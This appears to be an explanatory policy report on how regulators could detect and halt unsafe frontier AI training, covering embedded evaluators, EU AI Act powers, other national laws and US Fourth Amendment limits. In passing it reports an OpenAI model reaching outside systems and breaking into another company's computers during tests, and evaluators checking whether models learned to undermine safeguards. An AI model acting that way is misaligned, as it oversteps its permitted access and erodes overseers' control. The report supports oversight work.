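In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a voluntary version of this access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has since said it is also giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR.

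Assessors working inside an AI company could learn things that a regulator could not learn from a power meter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will test whether training gave the model an incentive to undermine its safeguards.

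However, the assessors have less access than an employee does. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors appear to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

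Employees may hesitate to speak even when the rules allow it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

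Publication has also caused conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports. Apollo can say when a redaction weakens its findings. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

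Even complete access would not remove the uncertainty in the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.

Embedded evaluators could help a regulator when an alarm goes off, since they may already know which run was active and which safeguards it had. But the regulator could not treat them as its own inspectors while the company chooses them, sets their scope and can end the arrangement. A law could require them to report suspected violations to the regulator, and protect any employee who speaks to the evaluators without the company's approval.

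## What powers do regulators have today?

To monitor training and follow up alarms, a regulator needs four legal powers: to make developers declare large training runs, to demand records or telemetry, to enter data centres, and to stop a run. None of the AI laws described below clearly provides all four. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but they mostly cover models and the companies that market them, not the data centres where training takes place.

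### Declaring a run in the European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm, for example through a biological incident, a cyberattack or loss of control over the model. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

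How far a run can get before the notice is due depends on which of those dates starts the two-week period. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about three days at 40% utilisation. If the two weeks began only then, the run could reach about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the notice was due. If they began when the developer reserved the chips, the notice could be due before training started. Mishcon's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, supports the earlier date, because developers have to plan training and allocate computing resources in advance. Erben and colleagues propose that the duty arise when a developer commits resources to pretraining, and they want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that a run will pass the threshold.

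The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require the developer to give the data centre, the number of chips or the dates of the run. If a meter detected training in a particular building, the regulator could not tell from the notice alone whether this was the declared run.

The Commission can also designate a model that it learns about in some other way, which could include an alarm from a data centre. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must substantiate the claim.

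It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act places the duty on the "provider", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* defines as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so a developer that plans a release cannot wait until the release date. But a company that trained a large model only for its own research might argue that it was not yet a provider. This would be a serious gap, because OpenAI's models reached outside systems during training and internal tests, before any release.

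### Demanding records

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must keep. Under Annex XI of the Act, this includes the computation used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can also request any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could reasonably argue that this covers chip-hour records and job logs, since the duty to notify depends on the amount of computation.

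Article 91 lets the Commission request information only from the developer, so it cannot use the article to ask the compute provider for its bills or the building's owner for its meter readings. The Commission could ask the developer for copies of the bills, but they would then come from the company under investigation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models as well as renting out chips, but the Commission could use this article only to ask them about compliance with their own duties as developers.

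Article 91 also suits individual requests better than continuous monitoring, because each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. A request for September's job logs meets these requirements easily, but a permanent feed of power readings would be harder to justify.

Developers have good reason to answer accurately. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, they face fines for failing to respond or for supplying incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, several times the roughly $139 million it would cost to rent the 100,000-chip cluster for a 29-day run at the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

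### Access to the model and its host machines

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 92, the Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

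*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lists what this access can include:

- the model's parameters and source code;
- the infrastructure used to host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The reference to hosting infrastructure is the closest the rules on models come to mentioning data centres, but the regulation does not specify whether it includes physical access. Everything else on the list concerns technical means of studying a model, so the reference more naturally means remote access. A developer would probably challenge a decision requiring it to let inspectors clamp current probes around its power cables. The power also applies only to models the Commission already knows about, so inspectors could hardly use it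 to search a building for an undeclared training run.

The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that would record the Commission's access. This helps keep the developer from learning how the experts test the model, but it leaves a gap in the developer's logs. The AI Office would need to keep its own record of the evaluation so that nobody mistook the gap for tampering or used it as an excuse for something else.

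The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their financial and organisational ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Under that test, Anthropic's payments to Faculty, its embedded evaluator, would weigh against appointing Faculty to examine Anthropic's models.

### Entering premises

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office can now enter a company's business premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can also order the company to keep data that it might otherwise delete. If a company refuses an inspection, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7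 million a day.

These powers apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, not to the models they run on. Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the model, along with those built into very large online platforms and search engines. It could therefore inspect a company over its chatbot, but a failure to declare a training run falls under the separate rules on models, which include no right of entry.

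An inspection of a chatbot might still turn up records of how the company trained the model. The AI Office may use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the same Act contains the duty to declare large models. On that wording, the Commission could use the records in a case about an undeclared training run. Its justification for using them would be weaker if it had opened the chatbot inspection to look for them.

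The right of entry also depends on whose building it is. It covers the premises of the "operator", which in the AI Act means a company such as the system's developer or distributor, not the firm that runs the data centre. The AI Office can enter if a developer trains in its own building, but its right to enter a rented hall is less clear. The power derives from the EU's market surveillance regulation, which covers premises that a business "uses" for its trade. The AI Office could argue that this includes a data hall where the developer rents chips.

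The AI Office's inspection power covers only premises in the EU. The largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking, including New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, are all in the United States. The AI Office can demand documents about a model trained there if the developer markets the model in Europe, but it cannot use this power to inspect the site. Even within the EU, it may need a national court's permission before an inspection.

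### What a national authority in the EU can do

Individual EU countries have less power over frontier training than the Commission does. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities handle other AI systems within their borders (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

National authorities can carry out inspections in their own territory at the AI Office's request. If they suspect a violation involving a system that the AI Office supervises, they can ask the Office to investigate, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it will act. In that time, the 100,000-chip cluster could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. An authority with evidence of an undeclared training run would do better to send that evidence directly to the Commission, which can designate a model as soon as it becomes aware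 of the model.

### Stopping a run

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of these measures expressly halts training. The Commission might argue that a pause reduces risk, but it can request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, provided it finds initial evidence of an infringement. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market. Its wording leaves room for other measures, but it is uncertain whether they could include a halt to training.

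Many developers would voluntarily stop a training run if threatened with exclusion from the European market. The threat would have less effect on a company that planned to use the model only internally or to release it elsewhere first.

The Commission may still be able to enforce safeguards that the Act does not itself require, but only if the developer offers them. When the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer could, for example, commit to pausing a run whenever it fails to resolve a serious alert within 30 minutes, or to giving the AI Office readings from an independent power meter.

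### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026. It calls informal compliance talks with developers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers as a fallback.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal information requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received these requests. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

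*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had recently, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are directly relevant to unsafe training, but the Commission still depends on the companies to answer them.

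Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computation. They call on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Under Article 91, the Commission could already start verifying by asking for a month's job records and comparing their total with the computation the developer declared.

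### The United States

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the order created the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly and required developers to report any run they planned to start within six months, which is earlier than the EU's notice. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty the rule was meant to implement.

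The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the act allows the president to obtain information, require companies to keep records, and inspect their "premises or property" where necessary to administer the act. Unlike the EU's Article 91, the provision as worded could apply to compute providers and data-centre owners as well as developers. But the government would have to connect the inspection to the act's national defence purposes. Congress has also renewed most of the act only for limited periods, and the power would lapse if the act expired. The power is investigative and would not by itself let an inspector stop a training run.

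The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives regulators no new power to demand records or enter a site.

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The bill would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Over a 29-day run, the penalty for one violation would be at most $7.25 million, or about 5% of the illustrative cost of renting the chips. A developer in a hurry might treat that as an ordinary expense, unless the board could also stop the run. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

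State laws have gone further than federal law, but they mainly require disclosure. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an early bill with a compute threshold, and in September 2025 signed a narrower one, SB 53. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report on new models when they release them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

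Those summaries could alert California to a dangerous unreleased model that the EU's market-based rules might miss. But SB 53 does not require notice before a training run begins, and does not itself give officials a right to collect telemetry, enter a data centre or halt training. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and it sets up a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

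### South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives regulators a clearer right of entry than the EU's rules on models do. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold the government set. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

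If the ministry suspects a violation, Article 40 lets it demand materials and send officials into the company's offices and workplaces to examine documents and other objects. If they confirm the violation, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. Such an order could in effect halt training if the company was training without the required safeguards.

Like the EU's powers, Article 40 applies to AI businesses, so it may not reach a data-centre owner that only rents out space. The power to order a company to stop matters more than the administrative fine, which is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), enough to rent the 100,000-chip cluster for about six minutes. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

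In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements can give it deep access, as they did when it tested OpenAI's model in July, but a developer can refuse a request for records or a visit.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate most data centres with a capacity of at least 1 MW as essential services, or at least 10 MW if they serve only their owner. Regulators could demand information and inspect sites to check that they were secure and resilient. A register of these sites would help an AI regulator find data centres. But inspectors checking a site's security would have no obvious authority to ask what model a customer was training.

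China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public. Certain providers must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, they have to explain the sources and types of their training data and how their algorithms work. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation.

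These powers cover the content of training, which physical monitoring cannot detect. But the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they give regulators no general power to monitor training runs. They also do not cover the registration of computing centres, which could fall under other Chinese rules.

### Reports of incidents and protection for staff

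Regulators can learn of unsafe training without entering a data centre if companies have to report incidents. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law requires reports within 72 hours.

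All these deadlines depend on the company recognising an incident. OpenAI did not connect its tests with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July 2026. A 15-day limit that started then would have expired in early August, about ten weeks after the first warning signs. SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in that physically harmed nobody would have to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The early warnings in May and June might not have met any of these definitions.

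If developers had to report near misses, the regulator would learn about problems earlier. For example, they might have to report every connection from an isolated training network to the live internet, whether or not it caused damage. The regulator would receive more reports of harmless incidents, but could compare them with network logs to find incidents companies had left out.

Regulators can also learn about violations from whistleblowers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the EU has introduced a confidential online tool for reporting suspected violations of the AI Act. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include a technician who noticed undeclared training on a rack of chips. California's general whistleblower law could still protect an employee who reported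 suspected lawbreaking, but a contractor or someone working for the compute provider could find it harder to tell whether they were protected.

### Using data gathered under other laws

Energy authorities, grid operators and customs officials already hold some of the information that an AI regulator needs. Whether they can share it depends on why they collected it and what the laws that govern them allow.

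The EU's annual energy returns could help the AI Office find data centres, but not detect a training run in progress. The AI Act requires authorities involved in applying it to cooperate with the AI Office. These do not usually include energy ministries, so the AI Office would need another legal basis to obtain the returns for individual sites.

American law can be stricter about data collected for statistics. If an agency collects data under a promise to use them only for statistical purposes, a federal law known as CIPSEA generally bars it from using them for regulation or law enforcement without the respondent's consent. If the Energy Information Administration made that promise for its proposed survey of data centres, an AI regulator could use the published totals but not an individual site's answers. Congress could avoid this by having data centres send a short registration form directly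 to the AI regulator.

Grid recordings like those in NERC's draft standard would be more useful, but they are meant to help prevent blackouts. To use them to detect undeclared training, an agency would need either its own power to demand them or a law allowing the grid bodies to share them.

Export controls don't cover domestic sales, which leaves a large gap in the country that produces or sells the chips. American exporters have to keep records of their shipments, but an American company needs no export licence to sell accelerators to an American data centre. Customs records are more helpful to a country that imports most of its accelerators, because they can show which company received the chips and when.

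AI regulators also face limits on how they use the information they collect. The AI Office, for example, can use the results of its inspections only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not share chip records for an unrelated tax or competition case. This makes the regulator less useful to other agencies, but it may make companies more willing to cooperate.

A new law could allow an energy authority to routinely send the AI regulator a site's name, location, owner and electrical capacity. It could require the regulator to make a specific request connected with an investigation before receiving detailed power readings, which reveal much more about the site's activity.

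### The powers that are missing

The table compares the laws and proposals by what they would allow a regulator to do about a training run. If a power is marked "not in this law" or similar, the regulator may still have it under another law.

| Jurisdiction and law | Must developers declare large runs? | Can officials demand records? | Can they enter a data centre? | Can they stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
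| EU: AI Act | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP; unclear for models never marketed | Yes, from the developer | For AI systems, at the company's premises in the EU; not under the rules on models | No express power; can keep a model off the market |
| US: Defense Production Act | Not since January 2025 | Yes, for the act's purposes | Yes, for the act's purposes | Not under the inspection power |
| California: SB 53 | No advance notice | Reports and summaries only | Not in this law | Not in this law |
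| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers submit results of safety measures; no clear advance notice | Yes, if officials suspect a violation | Yes, at an AI company's workplace | Possibly, by ordering it to stop a violation |
| UK: voluntary testing and the 2025 cybersecurity bill | Voluntary | Voluntary for AI; security information under the bill | Security inspections under the bill | Not in the bill for AI safety reasons |
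| China: Interim Measures of 2023 | Registration of certain public services, not of runs | Yes, about public services | Inspections of services; data centres not named | Can suspend a public service |

The most useful addition would be to require compute providers and data-centre owners to keep records and supply them to the AI regulator. In the EU, this would mean extending Article 91 beyond the developer. If a company trains in its own data centre, the requirement would also have to cover its chip supplier and electricity utility.

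A monitoring scheme would also need several other powers:

- to require notice before a large run begins, with the site, the number of chips and the expected dates, even if the developer does not plan to release the model;
- to order companies to preserve logs as soon as an alarm sounds;
- to enter any data centre where the training takes place, whoever owns it, and to install and seal meters there;
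- to receive data from other authorities for stated purposes;
- to order a short halt to a specified job while inspectors investigate.

Regulators should issue the order to preserve logs early, because it places little burden on an innocent company and protects evidence that nobody can recreate. The AI Office already has this power for AI systems, so the EU could extend it to models without inventing a new procedure.

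A power to halt training would need tighter conditions. The regulator could be allowed to stop a particular job for a few hours when a log shows a model acting outside its permitted bounds. Any longer halt would require stronger evidence and outside approval. The law should also state whether the developer may continue inference and safety tests during the halt. Otherwise, an inspector watching the meter could see a violation in activity that the developer believed was allowed.

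## When may a government search or monitor a private data centre?

Even if a legislature gave a regulator all these powers, a court might refuse to enforce some of them. In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. A court asks whether officials carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable.

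The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on surveillance technology, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), describes two tests for a search. Officials carry out a search if they physically intrude on private property to obtain information, or if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge or magistrate grants only if there is a fair probability that they will find such evidence. Regulators checking whether businesses follow the rules often have to meet only a lower standard.

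None of the leading cases concerns AI training. The closest involve a plumbing firm, a junkyard, hotels, a chemical plant, household electricity meters and mobile phones.

### Inspecting a business

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that it was unconstitutional for a federal statute to authorise workplace-safety inspections without a warrant. The case began when an inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Ferrol Barlow, refused to let the inspector into the working area without a warrant.

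However, the Court made the warrant easy to get. An inspector can get one by showing that the agency chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often it aims to inspect each type of workplace. The inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

This helps an AI regulator because its alarms may be weak evidence. If one site-day in 10,000 contained hidden training, only about 5% of the building meter's alarms would be true. The Supreme Court has never reduced "fair probability" to a percentage, but 5% would be hard to defend as a fair probability. A plan to inspect every large site twice a year, on random dates, would not require an alarm. The plan could also state in advance that sites with unexplained alarms will be inspected first.

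The three dissenting justices in the Barlow's case thought routine safety inspections were reasonable without a warrant, and objected to a warrant that required no probable cause. The Supreme Court majority replied that, without a warrant, inspectors in the field have almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when. The owner also learns from a warrant how far the search may go, which the majority considered particularly important when inspectors want documents.

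Under the ruling, regulators may use what employees tell them. An employer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in what staff see in their daily work, so a developer could not use the Fourth Amendment to suppress a technician's report of undeclared training. But the report would not entitle inspectors to enter and search the data centre.

### Is AI a closely regulated industry?

Inspectors can do without a warrant in a few industries that the government supervises closely. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection because the law met three conditions:

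- the government had a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant were necessary to make the regulation work;
- the law's rules were a sufficient substitute for a warrant, because they told the owner to expect inspections and limited their time, place and scope.

The Supreme Court has kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow, which could limit a regulator's use of it for data centres. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels because they posed no comparable "clear and significant" risk to the public. Most of the rules for hotels also applied to many other businesses, so treating hotels as closely regulated would have turned the exception into the rule.

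The best argument for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry is its potential for harm. If a model can break into other companies' computers during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the risk is easier to compare with mining or firearms than with hotels. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the Supreme Court held that the test is how pervasive and regular the regulation is, not how long it has existed, so it does not matter that the AI industry is new.

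But American regulation of frontier training is neither pervasive nor regular today. A developer needs no federal licence to start a run and has no reason to expect routine inspections. Under *Donovan v. Dewey*, a warrantless inspection may be unconstitutional if inspections are so infrequent or unpredictable that the owner doesn't really expect one. Congress could make the argument for the exception much stronger by licensing developers and setting an inspection schedule. Even so, a statute that works with warrants would be safer, since the regulator would lose little by having to obtain them.

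### Demanding a company's own records

In *Patel*, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked. Operators who refused could go to jail. The Court ruled against the ordinance because it punished them for refusing without first giving them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. Lawyers call this precompliance review. Little concluded in *Opinion analysis* that the Constitution now requires it for most government inspection programmes.

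The review can be simple. The Court suggested that an officer could issue a written demand on the spot, without probable cause, and that the operator could then ask an administrative judge to cancel it. If the officer reasonably suspected that the operator would tamper with the register, the officer could guard it until the hearing.

An AI regulator could follow the same procedure for job logs. It would order the developer to preserve the logs immediately and to hand them over by a deadline unless a judge upheld an objection. The deadline would have to be short, because a month-long dispute could last longer than the training run.

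In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court allowed an agency to demand reports from companies just to check that they were obeying the law, provided that the agency had authority over the subject and the demand was reasonably relevant and not too indefinite. A request for all of September's chip-hours by job would probably meet these conditions, but a company would probably challenge a request for "all records relating to AI" as too indefinite.

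### Satellite and thermal images

In the 1970s, the chemical company Dow refused to let the US Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan a second time. Instead of getting a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the site with a precision mapping camera. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that taking the photographs was not a search, because the aircraft was in public airspace and the outdoor areas of an industrial plant were more like open fields than the grounds of a home.

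The majority suggested, without deciding, that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that the public could not generally obtain, such as satellite technology. Forty years later, anyone can buy satellite images that show individual cooling fans, so the government would have a strong case that it may use them without a warrant. The Supreme Court had already accepted in the Barlow's case that an inspector may look, without a warrant, at anything the public can observe.

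The law on thermal imaging is less certain. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that this was a search because the imager was not in general public use and revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

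The government could answer that a data centre is not a home, a distinction the *Kyllo* majority itself drew to explain why *Dow Chemical* was decided differently. A data centre also releases most of its heat through equipment outdoors, where the operator can hardly expect to keep it secret. Private analysts already photograph this equipment with thermal cameras on drones, which weakens any claim that the technology is unavailable to the public.

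The operator would reply that the Fourth Amendment also protects commercial buildings, and that officials should not be able to use a sensor to learn what they would need a warrant to see in person. It could also cite *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court repeated that a search is still a search however little it reveals, even if an officer barely opens a front door and sees only the rug. The Supreme Court has not decided how these arguments apply to a business. Officials could probably use images of rooftop condensers to tell whether a site is operating without getting a warrant. Using a sensor to tell through the walls which halls are busy would be much more likely to require one.

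### Records that other companies hold

In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they share with a business. The cases concerned cheques and deposit slips held by a bank, and the phone numbers a caller had dialled. Under this "third-party doctrine", obtaining such records did not count as a search of the customer. If the doctrine applied in full, an AI regulator could demand a utility's meter readings or a compute provider's bills, and the developer could not object on Fourth Amendment grounds.

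The Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police had conducted a search when they obtained records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's mobile had connected to over seven days. In June 2026, the Court limited the doctrine further in *Chatrie*, by six votes to three.

After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google's records could place a phone to within about 20 metres about every two minutes. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of data for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

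The Supreme Court rejected the government's arguments that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Two hours of data can reveal a visit to a clinic or a political meeting, and police who can pick any two hours from a complete record have access to all of it. The Court also found that users do not really "share" such data, because they generate it through ordinary phone use and regard it as their own, like emails or photographs stored on a company's servers.

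In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) derive a two-part test of whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the customer shared them so that the third party could use them. They expect long arguments over which types of data are sensitive enough. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* argues that businesses, too, now have stronger grounds to contest broad demands for digital records.

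That may be true of some records, but the reasoning in *Chatrie* concerns people. The Court worried that the government could follow anyone into a home, a doctor's office or a place of worship. A data centre's computing schedule reveals nothing of that kind. In *Morton Salt*, the Court said that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. How far *Chatrie* protects a company's data is therefore unsettled and may depend on the type of record.

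### A utility's power data

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the most relevant decision on electricity readings in 2018. The city of Naperville, Illinois, owned the local utility and had replaced residents' meters with smart ones that recorded consumption every 15 minutes. A residents' group, Naperville Smart Meter Awareness, sued. The court held that collecting the data was a search, because the readings could show when people were at home and which appliances they were using. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine, partly because residents had no real choice about having a meter.

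The court still found the search reasonable. The city was modernising its grid, not looking for criminals, and its utility did not readily give the data to the police. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or officials outside the utility could see the data more easily.

An AI regulator's monitoring would differ from Naperville's in two ways. The regulator would need at least two readings a second to detect the iteration cadence, or 1,800 in each of Naperville's 15-minute intervals, and it would be an outside agency looking for violations. An operator could cite both differences in court. The Naperville decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the New Carlisle and Fairwater sites are in those states.

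The regulator's best reply is that the Seventh Circuit was protecting homes. A utility's readings from a 500 MW industrial site don't show when anyone showers or goes to bed. The operator also negotiated its grid connection as a commercial customer and knows that the utility will watch its load closely. If the utility is a private company that already records this data for its own purposes, the regulator has a better argument for applying the third-party doctrine than Naperville, which collected the data itself.

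A regulator can probably request a site's monthly electricity consumption or maximum load without a warrant. It is less certain that it can request high-frequency recordings without one, particularly if it tells the utility to start making them. A private company that collects data on the government's instructions can count as the government's agent, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out in his separate opinion in *Chatrie*. The regulator would then be in much the same legal position as if it had installed the equipment itself.

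### A provider's customer records

The law probably protects some of a compute provider's records more than others. Billing records are the easiest for a regulator to obtain. They show hours of use on the provider's own machines, and the customer expects the provider to use that information to charge them. They closely resemble the bank records in the older cases, which *Chatrie* distinguished but did not overrule.

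A regulator that wants a customer's code, training data or model parameters should expect to need a warrant or an order against the developer itself. These files resemble the emails and documents that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Chatrie* as a user's own, wherever they are stored. Justice Gorsuch would reach the same result through property law. He reasoned that location data was the user's property even on Google's servers, because Google's agreement called it the user's information and let the user edit or delete it. A cloud contract that lets a customer keep ownership of its files would support the same argument.

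The law is less clear on telemetry, such as records of network traffic and chip utilisation. Providers collect it for maintenance and customers may never look at it, so it resembles the provider's own business records. But phone companies also kept mast records for their own purposes, and *Carpenter* protected those. A developer could argue that detailed telemetry reveals how it trains its models, which it never intended anyone else to study. The regulator could answer that *Carpenter* protected personal privacy, not commercial secrets. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

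The provider has rights separate from the customer's and can insist on precompliance review under *Patel*. It would have more trouble resisting a general duty to report. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions, because the rules described the required information and limited it to what the law's purpose called for. A rule that made providers report every customer who uses more than a set number of chip-hours would be structured similarly.

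A demand for data about all of a provider's customers is riskier. Chatrie's lawyers compared the first stage of the Google search to a search under a general warrant, the kind of unlimited search the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The Court left that question, and the validity of the whole warrant, to the appeals court. Justice Jackson thought at least the second and third stages were unlawful, because the warrant let officers decide, without any criteria, whose data to examine more closely. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

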